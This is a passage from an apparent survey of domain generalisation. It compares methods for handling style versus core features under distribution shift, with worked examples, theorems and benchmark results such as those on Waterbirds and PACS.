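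Fang and colleagues (2022) tested these explanations separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They ruled out the number of training images, language supervision and the loss function as reasons for the large gain. Robustness changed substantially when they replaced ImageNet photographs with YFCC, a collection of photographs from Flickr. They conclude that CLIP's robustness is "dominated by the choice of the training distribution". They think captions are still useful, mainly because they make it easy to assemble large and varied datasets.

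Burgert and colleagues found that CLIP's pattern of accuracy was the closest to that of people in their tests, and they instead suggest that this came from learning from language. But they compared finished models that also differed in their training images, so their results can't separate the effect of language from that of the images, as Fang's experiments were designed to do.

One interpretation of Fang's conclusion about the training distribution is that variety makes a distribution good. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) describes Fang's claim as one about the diversity of the training images, but treats the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. A web collection has more variety than ImageNet, but it's also more likely to contain the styles that appear in the tests. A model that has seen thousands of sketches may do well on sketches without having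 learned to ignore style in general, which is why other researchers later retrained CLIP without renditions.

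## Using style instead of ignoring it

Invariance penalties and randomly varied styles both aim to make a model ignore style. The opposing view is that this discards useful information. With the coloured digits, the test domain is designed to make colour misleading, yet anyone who knew that it reverses the colours could swap the meanings of red and green and be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% using shape. Colour is uninformative only when it agrees with the label exactly half the time.

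If the shift is mild, nobody even needs to know about it. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give a small example in which the cost of ignoring style is easy to calculate. The task, loosely modelled on skin cancer, is to predict a quantity $Y$ from two causes, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and two symptoms, $X_3$ and $X_4$:

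$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + U_Y, \qquad X_3 = Y + U_3 + t, \qquad X_4 = Y + U_4.$$

Each $U$ is independent noise with variance 1, and $t$ is zero in the training data. In the new population both causes also rise by $t$, which does no harm because $Y$ rises with them. But the extra $t$ in $X_3$ makes the model's predictions less accurate, so $X_3$ is a style feature and $X_4$ is a core feature. The table shows the expected squared error in the new population.

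| Features used | No shift | $t = 1$ | $t = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| Both causes and $X_4$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both causes only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The error with all four features is $\tfrac{1}{3} + t^2/9$. Dropping the style feature therefore reduces the error only when $t$ exceeds about 1.22, which is more than a standard deviation of the noise. Below that, dropping it increases the error, just as the CoRe penalty reduces accuracy on unshifted photographs.

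### Sixteen tasks with real shifts

Are the shifts that people meet in practice mostly on the mild side? Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, looked at 16 classification tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Most came from TableShift, a benchmark for distribution shifts in tables. The columns have plain meanings, such as age or education, so the researchers could consult published studies, government sources and a doctor about which features cause the outcome. They sorted the features as follows:

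- Causal features almost certainly affect the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects them.
- Arguably causal features include all of these, plus features whose influence might run both ways or is plausible but uncertain.
- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the outcome.

For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can make people gain weight. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal.

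The domains follow ordinary social and administrative lines. Six of the tasks show the range:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | White people | People of other races |
| Income of at least $56,000 | 23 | 15 | 4 | Eight US regions | New England |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | High school diploma or more | No diploma |
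| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | Rest of the US | The South |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | Other insurance or none | Medicare |
| Poverty | 54 | 43 | 15 | US citizens | Non-citizens |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models across the sets of features, using tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shifts. In all 16 tasks, the models with all the features had the highest accuracy both inside and outside the training domains, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features did at least as well as those with the causal features in every task. In seven tasks, models limited to the causal features did little more than predict the more common answer every time.

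In seven tasks, models using only causal features lost significantly more accuracy when moved to a new domain than models using all the features. They lost less only when predicting deaths in hospital, where the causal model was again just predicting the more common outcome.

The size of the advantage varies widely. For income, accuracy in New England ranges from roughly 60% to 80%, depending on the features. For diabetes and unemployment, all the accuracies, from a constant guess to the full set of features, are within about one percentage point of each other. For deaths in hospital, they are within about two. In these three tasks, the more common answer is right more than 80% of the time, which leaves little room for any feature to help. The conclusions still held under balanced accuracy, which weights both answers equally.

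The most surprising result is that adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had them. On their own, the anti-causal features were no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly outside those domains.

Because the sorting relies on judgement, the researchers trained another 468,000 models, mostly to check it. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and drew 500 random subsets of the features for each of 14 tasks. Subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly in an online learning tool. The better subsets all lacked the feature that records which skill the question tests. How often each skill comes up varies a lot between schools, but the skill is almost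 certainly a cause of whether the pupil answers correctly, so this exception doesn't support the case for causal features.

They also ran invariant causal prediction, which searches for sets of variables with a stable relationship to the outcome, on the six tasks with suitable data. In four tasks it rejected every set, which suggests that no relationship was fully stable even across the training domains, although with samples this large a test can reject a set over very small differences. It identified causes only in the unemployment task, where it selected a person's relationship to the head of the household and whether they had worked in the past week. The second is plainly an effect of unemployment.

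### What the sixteen tasks leave open

None of this contradicts the proof by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues that predicting from a stable set of variables is optimal, because the proof concerns the worst permitted shift. Test domains such as New England or Medicare patients weren't chosen to make a model fail, and a single test domain per task can't show what the worst one would be. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but doubt that its assumptions often hold in data like theirs. They think advocates of causal methods should now produce real datasets on which those methods perform better. In their simulations, causal features performed better only when the shift was strong and affected only the anti-causal features.

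They also point to a case in which using every feature could be dangerous. In the 1990s, researchers built a model to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. A later study pointed out that patients with asthma had died less often than others, because hospitals sent them to intensive care. If a model treated asthma as a sign of low risk, hospitals following it would send these patients home and take away the treatment that had kept their risk low. Splitting the hospital records by region or insurance would not reveal the problem, because the shift begins when somebody acts on the predictions.

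A second gap between the experiment and the dispute about style is that causal features are not the same as core features. In the skin cancer example, $X_4$ is a symptom, so a causal selection would exclude it, even though its distribution given $Y$ never changes. Excluding it doubles the error from 0.50 to 1.00. Some of the anti-causal features in the 16 tasks may also be core features, which would explain why adding them helped. Some selections were also very small, with five features out of 7,491 for deaths in hospital.

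These results are strong evidence that restricting a table of personal data to the known causes of the outcome is a poor way to prepare a model for a new region or population. They provide little evidence about models that keep all their core features and drop only style, and even less about images, where style can be as arbitrary as a compression setting. Nastl and Hardt offer a simple explanation for their result. If the domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best prediction for each kind of person is the same everywhere, so a model that comes close to it in one domain will do well in the others.

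### Recalibrating style without labels

A model could benefit from style without the risk if it learned how style relates to class in the new domain. It could learn this directly from labelled data in that domain, but Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) proved in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* that unlabelled data can be enough.

They start from stable features, for which the probability of each class given the feature is the same in all domains. (The shadow on a scan would not qualify if the disease is commoner at some hospitals than at others.) Informative features without this property are unstable, and these play the part of style. The method, called Stable Feature Boosting, has five steps:

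1. On the training domains, learn a predictor that uses only stable features, for example with IRM. Also learn unstable features that are independent of the stable ones given the class.
2. In the new domain, let the stable predictor give every unlabelled input a provisional label $\hat Y$.
3. Train a new classifier to predict the provisional labels from the unstable features alone.
4. Correct its probabilities for the errors in the provisional labels.
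5. Combine the corrected probabilities with those of the stable predictor.

Step 3 has to leave out the stable features. The stable predictor already matches its own labels perfectly, so a joint classifier would learn to give style no weight.

For two classes, the correction in step 4 is

$$P(Y = 1 \mid X_{\text{style}}) = \frac{P(\hat Y = 1 \mid X_{\text{style}}) + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1},$$

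where $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ are the proportions of class 0 and class 1 that receive the right provisional label. Nobody needs true labels to estimate them if the stable predictor is well calibrated, meaning that it is right 75% of the time when it is 75% confident.

Suppose shape gives the right provisional label for 75% of digits in each class, and only 10% of red digits in the new domain belong to class 1. Then $0.1 \times 0.75 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 30\%$ of red digits receive the provisional label 1. The formula gives $(0.30 + 0.75 - 1)/0.5 = 0.10$, the true share of red digits in class 1.

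Step 5 adds the two pieces of evidence as logits and subtracts what they have in common, the overall frequency of the class:

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y{=}1 \mid \text{both}) = \text{logit}\,P(Y{=}1 \mid X_{\text{stable}}) + \text{logit}\,P(Y{=}1 \mid X_{\text{style}}) - \text{logit}\,P(Y{=}1).$$

If a red digit's shape gives class 1 a probability of 0.75, and the classes are equally common, the combined logit is $1.10 - 2.20 - 0 = -1.10$, where the terms come from shape, colour and the class prior, in that order. This gives class 1 a probability of 0.25, so the prediction follows colour rather than shape.

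This method relies on the stable and unstable features being independent given the class. If the shape predictor misread green digits more often than red ones, those errors would distort the relationship the new classifier learns between colour and class. In theory the stable predictor only has to be better than chance, but a weak one needs far more unlabelled data, because $\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1$ is then close to zero and dividing by it magnifies every sampling error.

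In the reversed domain of coloured digits, the method raised accuracy from 70.6% with the stable predictor alone to 88.1%, compared with 89.9% for a network trained on labelled data from that domain. The method also came close to the best possible accuracy on artificial data that violated the independence assumption because one feature directly influenced the other. Eastwood and colleagues suspect that some weaker condition is enough, but haven't identified it.

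On PACS, the set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the gains were smaller.

| Test domain | Ordinary training | Stable features only | With recalibrated style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 93.0% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| Art paintings | 79.3% | 78.1% | 80.4% |
| Cartoons | 74.3% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| Sketches | 65.4% | 69.7% | 71.8% |

Recalibration added between 2 and 3 points in every domain. It added 17.5 points on the digits, where colour was by design a much better guide than shape. On a medical image dataset, all the methods did about equally well once properly tuned. Finding a stable, well-calibrated predictor is probably the hardest part, and the method inherits any failure of IRM or whatever else supplies that predictor.

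### Weighting the training domains by style

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, give style a different job. They allow the link between core features and the class to differ between domains. The same dark outline at night might usually be a deer in one forest and a wild pig in another. In their method, LADDER, style never feeds into a prediction directly. It determines how much each training domain should count:

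1. Train one encoder for core features, using gradient reversal to remove information about the domain, and another for style features that identify the domain. Then freeze both.
2. For each training domain, fit a separate classifier on the core features and store the distribution of the style features.
3. Collect unlabelled inputs from the new domain, and measure the distance $d_e$ between their style distribution and that of each training domain $e$.
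4. Average the logits of the classifiers from the $K$ nearest domains, using the weights below.

$$w_e = \frac{\exp(-d_e/\tau)}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_K} \exp(-d_j/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_K$ is the set of the $K$ nearest domains, and all other domains get a weight of zero. The constant $\tau$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. If $K = 2$, $\tau = 1$, and the two nearest domains are at distances 1 and 2, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

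The method makes sense only if domains that look alike also follow similar rules. Jiang's team state this as a smoothness assumption,

$$d(\eta_e, \eta_{e'}) \le L \, W_1(\nu_e, \nu_{e'}),$$

where $\eta_e$ is the rule that links core features to the class in domain $e$, $\nu_e$ is the domain's style distribution, and $L$ is a constant. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one has to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other. Unlabelled data can't confirm the assumption for a new domain. Two hospitals with identical scanners may apply different thresholds when they diagnose the same disease, and LADDER would treat them as one.

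LADDER relies on style distributions that differ between domains, so it would have no useful signal on the coloured digits, where about half the digits are red in every domain and the distributions are nearly identical. Stable Feature Boosting succeeds there because it uses how colour and shape occur together.

Jiang and colleagues tested LADDER on two collections. FMoW has satellite images of 62 types of land use, with years as the training domains. iWildCam has pictures of 182 animal species from automatic cameras, and they trained on 64 camera locations. ARM-CML is an earlier method that gives the classifier an average summary of the unlabelled batch. Macro F1 is a score that weights rare and common species equally.

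| Method | FMoW, accuracy | FMoW, worst region | iWildCam, accuracy | iWildCam, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.7% | 30.7% | 42.3% | 11.2% |
| ARM-CML | 47.9% | 29.5% | 54.1% | 14.7% |
| LADDER, equal weights | 49.7% | 30.5% | 44.4% | 4.5% |
| LADDER | 50.2% | 31.5% | 61.7% | 11.6% |

On FMoW, LADDER beat ordinary training by 3.5 points, and still beat it by 3.0 when every training domain got the same weight. Style therefore contributed about half a point, and the rest of the gain came from the encoders and from averaging several classifiers. Style mattered much more on iWildCam, where equal weights lowered accuracy by 17 points. But LADDER's macro F1 score there was barely higher than that of ordinary training and lower than that of ARM-CML, so the improvement in accuracy must be mostly in common species.

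Both methods need a batch of inputs from the new domain before they can adjust their predictions, and on iWildCam, LADDER also needs a label showing which camera took each picture. Jiang's team still call this domain generalisation, since the trained networks stay fixed and only the weights change. Under Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's stricter definition, where the learner is given no data from the test domain, both methods count as domain adaptation.

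### What a few labels can do

Sometimes a few labelled examples from the new domain are also available. Kostin and colleagues asked how many are needed before knowledge of stable relationships helps. They studied linear regression with plenty of training data and several candidate models, each using a different subset of the features. If $\Delta$ is the difference between two candidates' expected errors in the new domain, then roughly $1/\Delta$ labelled examples are enough to get the benefit of the better one, as long as the number of examples also exceeds a minimum that grows with the number of features. The requirement grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. They also proved that with far fewer than $1/\Delta$ examples, no algorithm can reliably avoid an extra error of the order of $\Delta$.

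In the skin cancer example, the choice between all four features and the set without $X_3$ has $\Delta = 0.06$ at $t = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.83$ at $t = 3$. Ignoring constant factors and the minimum, that means about 18 labelled examples for the small shift and one or two for the large one. Stable features help most when the shift is large, and a few labels are then enough to rule out the bad candidates. When the shift is small, the labels may fail to separate the candidates, but choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

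The same example shows how training domains can be misleading. Suppose there are two training domains that differ only in $X_1$. Invariant causal prediction then returns $X_1$ alone, because it is the only variable common to all the sets that pass its test. If $X_2$ later shifts as well, the error of a model that uses only $X_1$ grows without limit. IRM uses all four features, and its error is also unbounded. The shifts in $X_2$ and $X_3$ are unseen shift directions, since neither variable differs between the training domains.

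Kostin and colleagues recommend keeping every set that passes the test and using the labelled examples to choose among them. These sets include the best stable set, which consists of the two causes and $X_4$. In their simulations with eight candidates, four labelled examples were too few to rule out the bad candidates at medium shifts, but eight examples worked much better. Their procedure also compares every candidate with a model trained only on the new labels and falls back on that model if no candidate is close to it, which limits the harm from bad candidates.

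### Average and worst-case accuracy

Suppose that nine out of ten new populations in the skin cancer example have no shift, and the tenth has $t = 3$. The average error is 0.43 with all four features and 0.50 without $X_3$. In the tenth population, the error is 1.33 with $X_3$ and 0.50 without it. A company that will use the model in hundreds of places and cares about the total number of mistakes should keep $X_3$. A clinic that might be the tenth population has good reason to drop it. The two can disagree about which model to use even if they agree on every fact about $X_3$, so more experiments like those of Nastl and Hardt would not resolve the disagreement.

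Eastwood and colleagues mention an intermediate option from their earlier work, in which the user sets how likely the model should be to do well in a new domain. Here, a setting of 90% would favour keeping $X_3$, while 95% would favour dropping it. To choose a setting, the user has to know how often severe shifts occur, and a few training domains give little evidence about that.

The conflict eases if data from the new domain is available before the model is used. A hospital can run a thousand of its own scans through a model before relying on it, and a recalibrated style feature may then help even if its link to the disease has reversed. This isn't possible for an app that has to identify an animal from a single picture, because one grey animal isn't enough to show whether grey still indicates an elephant.

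## Whether core and style can be told apart when domains are not recorded

Invariant risk minimisation, matching within classes and LADDER all require a record of which domain each training example came from. Without it, the training data is just a pool of inputs and class labels, which in general doesn't contain enough information to separate core features from style. Methods that seem to separate them rely on an extra assumption or on labels from another source.

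### Why domain labels are missing or wrong

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) point out in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* that domain labels can be hard to obtain and that privacy rules can make them unavailable. There can also be too many possible labels. A medical image may come with a device number, a hospital and a department, and it's unclear which should define the domains.

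Domains can also blend into one another. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict house prices using houses built between 1900 and 1950, then tested them on houses built after 1950. The training years have no natural boundaries, so they split the period into five decades to apply IRM. IRM's worst-case error was 0.68, compared with 0.67 for ordinary training.

A recorded domain label may also fail to identify which feature differs between the domains. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that diagnosed one sex more accurately than the other. Balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data didn't help. Later work found that the model used chest drains and ECG wires to predict disease, and that these appeared in different proportions of men's and women's X-rays. Once the test data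 were balanced for these objects, the model was equally accurate for both sexes.

Alloula's team built four datasets with this structure. In one, the presence of a pacemaker matched the presence of disease in 95% of X-rays of one sex and 80% of the other. Using sex, or its equivalent in the other datasets, to define the groups gave worse results than ordinary training in 10 of 16 experiments. Pacemakers indicate disease in both sexes, so balancing the sexes leaves the misleading link in place.

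Choosing better groups would require already knowing about the pacemakers. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) calls this a paradox, because one needs good domains to find the spurious correlations, but has to know which correlations are spurious to define good domains.

### Two explanations for the same data

A small example shows why more data can't solve the problem. Suppose 2,000 images are split equally between two classes, and each image has two features, A and B, each of which points to one of the classes. A points to the right class 90% of the time and B 80% of the time, independently of each other given the class.

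Two quite different histories could have produced these images. In both, the images come from two domains of 1,000 images each.

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **If A is style:** domain 1 (A 100%, B 80%) | 800 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| domain 2 (A 80%, B 80%) | 640 | 160 | 160 | 40 |
| Total | 1,440 | 360 | 160 | 40 |
| **If B is style:** domain 1 (A 90%, B 95%) | 855 | 45 | 95 | 5 |
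| domain 2 (A 90%, B 65%) | 585 | 315 | 65 | 35 |
| Total | 1,440 | 360 | 160 | 40 |

The totals are identical, so only someone who knows which domain each image came from can tell which feature changed. Adding a million more pooled images would only make the estimates of the same four proportions more precise. The images could even come from a single domain, with both features core.

Ordinary training produces a model that relies on A, because A is right in 360 of the 520 cases where the two disagree. If B is style, the model's accuracy stays at 90% however B changes. If A is style, the model's accuracy falls to 10% in a new domain where A is right only 10% of the time, while a model that relied on B would still score 80%.

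### What the impossibility theorems prove

Lin and colleagues proved that this problem is general. They define the features to keep as the direct causes of the class, which is not quite the definition of core features, though both definitions pick the same feature in the example above. They showed that for any pooled distribution of inputs and labels that includes style features related to the class, another process generates exactly the same distribution but has stable features that include some of the original style features. An algorithm that sees only inputs and labels must give the same answer for both processes, so it is wrong about at least one.

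To test this, they built a counterpart to the coloured digits, in which colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in every domain and shape is the unreliable feature. When the domains are pooled, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and shape 75% of the time in both datasets. IRM with domain labels scored 66.4% in the test domain when shape was core and 84.7% when colour was core. Ordinary training scored 14.5% and 80.1%, respectively.

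*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) gives a similar proof for graph data. It also reports that two methods for guessing the domains did worse than ordinary training.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved an earlier theorem for data without even class labels. The paper studies networks meant to describe each image by a few numbers, each tracking one factor, such as position or colour. If the images are generated by independent latent variables $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, with $d > 1$, then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, although every component of $f(z)$ depends on every component of $z$.

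The simplest case is a rotation. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard normal variables, so are

$$\frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Images alone can't show whether the "true" factors are the original pair or the rotated one. The theorem extends this result to distributions that a rotation would change, such as uniform ones.

Neither theorem proves that learning must fail on real images. Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure that a method can exploit, but that exploiting it requires assumptions about both the model and the data. Their experiments suggest that the usual assumptions were too weak. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets, and the random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method. They also found no way to identify the good models without labels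 for the factors.

### Information that removes the obstacle

Lin and colleagues propose using extra information that often comes with the data, such as the time or place of each observation. Their method, ZIN, uses this variable $Z$ to split the examples into domains. It chooses the split that makes an invariance penalty as large as possible, while the classifier learns to make the penalty small. Under some technical assumptions, the method finds the right features if two conditions hold, and can fail if either doesn't:

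- Once the stable features are known, $Z$ gives no further information about the class.
- For every style feature, some split based on $Z$ changes its relationship to the class.

In the example with A and B, the date of each image would be enough if all the images from domain 1 were taken before June and all the others after it. The date would not be suitable if one class were a disease that is more common in winter, because it would then help to predict the class directly.

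Using the year of construction as $Z$ reduced the worst-case error for house prices to 0.48. In another test, models trained on satellite data from elsewhere classified land cover in Africa. Accuracy was 58.3% with ordinary training, 66.1% when ZIN used location, and 62.5% when it used climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy with climate to a violation of the first condition, since climate itself helps predict land cover.

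The second condition mattered in a test on detecting smiles in face photographs, with gender as the style feature. ZIN had no gender labels, but it could use other recorded attributes, such as youth and eyeglasses. With one attribute, its accuracy in the worst test domain was 47.6%, the same as for ordinary training. With seven, it was 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for IRM with domains based on gender.

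Repeated views of the same object, linked by an ID variable, can also separate core from style. In the example, if A differed between two views of one object and B didn't, A would be style and B would be core. If someone can name the style, a classifier can supply the missing domain labels, for instance by sorting photographs from renditions.

Recorded domains are the most direct way to tell core from style, provided the domains differ enough. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that two additional domains are enough to recover a broad class of causal models, as long as the mechanisms stay fixed and the distributions of the latent sources change. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that recovery is statistically impossible when the domains have too little diversity, even if every domain is labelled.

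### Inferring domains from a reference model

Creager and colleagues try to do without any such information. Their method, environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), has three steps:

1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$ on the pooled data, usually by ordinary training.
2. Keep this model fixed, and give each training example $i$ a probability $q_i(d)$ of belonging to domain $d$. Adjust these probabilities to make the IRM penalty on the reference model as large as possible.
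3. Train a new model with IRM, or another method that needs domains, on the inferred domains.

The loss in each inferred domain is a weighted average,

$$\tilde R^d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i q_i(d)\,\ell(\tilde\Phi(x_i), y_i),$$

so step 2 searches for the division of the data under which the reference model looks least stable.

Creager and colleagues proved that if the reference model uses only style, the best division puts the examples where style agrees with the class in one domain and those where it disagrees in the other. In the example above, a reference model that follows A would produce domains of 1,800 and 200 images. A predicts the class correctly for every image in the first domain and none in the second, while B is correct for 80% of the images in each. IRM would therefore discard A and keep B.

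If A is style, the method should do this. But it would make the same division if B were style, and would then discard the core feature. The method implicitly assumes that the reference model has learned style.

When the assumption holds, inferred domains can work better than recorded ones. In the original coloured digits, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one recorded domain and 90% in the other, a much smaller contrast than the 100% and 0% possible with inferred domains. EIIL scored 68.4% in the test domain, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the recorded domains, a difference within the margin of error.

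Creager and colleagues also tested EIIL on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures pasted onto photographs of land or water. About 95% of the 4,795 training images show a bird in its usual habitat, and only 56 show a waterbird on land. The standard score is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. EIIL raised it from 60.3% to 78.7%. The best comparison is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst group. It reached 84.6%, but it needs to know every training example's group.

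EIIL fails when the reference model learns the core feature. Creager and colleagues showed this by reducing label noise in the coloured digits. With less than 10% noise, shape predicts the label better than colour even in the pooled data, so the reference model learns shape. EIIL then trains the new model to ignore shape and does badly, while ordinary training does well. In Lin and colleagues' version, where colour is the core feature, EIIL scored 17.8% and ordinary training scored 80.1%.

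### Just Train Twice

A simpler method skips the invariance penalty and gives more weight to the examples that a first model gets wrong. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a first model in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies in an error set $E$.
3. Train a second model with each example in $E$ repeated $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times, which minimises

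$$\lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{i \in E} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Suppose again that the first model follows A, and so misclassifies 200 of the 2,000 images. If each of these counts nine times, A is right for 1,800 images and wrong for the equivalent of 1,800, so it no longer predicts the class, while B is still right 80% of the time. If each counts twenty times, A is right only 31% of the time, and the second model will learn to predict the opposite of what A indicates. The weight therefore needs careful tuning.

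This method also assumes that the first model relies on style. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, state the assumption as a formula. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples in which style agrees with the class, and $\epsilon$ the rate at which the first model departs from style, taken to be the same for all groups. The share of the first model's errors in which style and class disagree is

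$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, this share is 72%, although such examples make up only 5% of the data. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the share falls to 17%.

Real error sets are more mixed. In Liu and colleagues' error set for Waterbirds, a little under half of the images showed a bird in the wrong habitat. Nearly all the rest were waterbirds on water, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

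The table shows worst-group accuracy on four datasets. The datasets' misleading links are between bird type and background, hair colour and gender, contradiction and negation words, and toxicity and mentions of demographic groups.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
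| Group DRO, groups known | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Just Train Twice closed three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, without group labels for the training data. (Results for ordinary training on Waterbirds range from 57% to 73% across these papers, so they are comparable only within a paper.)

### The labels hidden in the tuning

Both methods require choosing settings, most importantly how long to train the first model. If it trains too long, it memorises the exceptions and makes no informative errors. Liu and colleagues chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on held-out validation examples that did have group labels. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA.

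Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, compare worst-group accuracy with and without these validation labels.

| | Waterbirds, labels | Waterbirds, no labels | CelebA, labels | CelebA, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.1% | 54.3% |
| EIIL | 78.7% | 64.5% | 77.8% | 41.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 71.2% | 81.1% | 48.3% |

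Without the labels, most of the benefit disappears, and on CelebA both methods do worse than ordinary training. Alloula and colleagues (2025) similarly found that, without group labels for choosing the settings, Just Train Twice improved on ordinary training only for handwritten digits, and not for X-rays, faces or online comments. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) reports that its method also lost a lot of accuracy on CelebA without validation labels, though less on Waterbirds.

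These methods can work with few labels. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% with only 119 labelled validation images. But someone has to suspect that the model relies on the background before they can label it, and these methods were supposed to remove the need for that knowledge.

Anyone who has such labels can also train on them directly. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer of a network, on validation data with equal numbers from each group. In Garg and colleagues' comparison, deep feature reweighting reached 92.1% on Waterbirds and 86.9% on CelebA, while Just Train Twice reached 86.7% and 81.1%. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that last-layer retraining helps only to the extent that it makes the groups more balanced.

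### Replacing labels with an assumption

Some newer methods use no group labels. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trains the first model fully, blurs every training image, and notes which predictions change. The idea is that a shared rule such as "water means waterbird" survives blurring, while memorised exceptions don't. On Waterbirds, predictions changed for 70% of the birds in the wrong habitat, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Using these changes to rebalance the data raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups.

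This result comes from one training run on one dataset, and it may depend on the choice of blur. Blurring removes fine detail but keeps coarse structure and colour, which suits a task where the style feature is the background. If style were a fine detail, such as compression artefacts, the same blur might pick out the wrong examples.

Pezeshki and colleagues' method, XRM, trains two networks on different halves of the data. During training, each network's confident mistakes on the other half gradually replace the correct labels there, which makes both networks rely more on whatever they learned first. XRM then puts every example that either network gets wrong after training into one domain and the rest into another. It chooses the settings that replace the most labels, so tuning needs no group labels. Group DRO on the resulting domains reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds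 and 89.1% on CelebA, about as good as with human group labels.

XRM works if networks learn style fastest. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this assumption on four versions of the coloured digits. In all four, colour is easier to learn than shape. Each row of the table describes two versions with identical pooled training data.

| Agreement with the label, pooled | Shape is core: ordinary training | Shape is core: XRM | Colour is core: ordinary training | Colour is core: XRM |
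|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | 37% | 71% | 85% | 57% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | 67% | 82% | 75% | 40% |

XRM performs better than ordinary training whenever shape is the core feature, and worse whenever colour is. The training data can't show which method to use, so the choice depends on knowledge of the task. A bird's background is easy to learn and likely to mislead, but a bright spot on a scan may be just as easy to learn and be the disease itself, in which case XRM would train the model to ignore it.

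## Whether methods that suppress style beat ordinary training

Most of the methods described so far beat ordinary training in their inventors' experiments. Those experiments used different data, networks and amounts of tuning, so they don't show whether suppressing style is a good choice in general. To test that, researchers use shared datasets with several domains. They train on all but one domain, measure accuracy on the one left out, repeat this for each domain and average the results.

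Five image datasets appear in most of these comparisons.

| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Main change between domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, art paintings, cartoons, sketches | 7 | Rendition |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product pictures, everyday photographs | 65 | Rendition |
| DomainNet | Six, including clip art and sketches | 345 | Rendition |
| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 5 | How people collected the pictures |
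| TerraIncognita | Four locations of wildlife cameras | 10 | Place, and how common each animal is |

PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet mainly test style shifts in the everyday sense, such as from photographs to sketches. Their held-out domains contain unfamiliar styles, and seldom pair a familiar style with a different class. VLCS and TerraIncognita contain only photographs, but differences in background and camera can also count as style.

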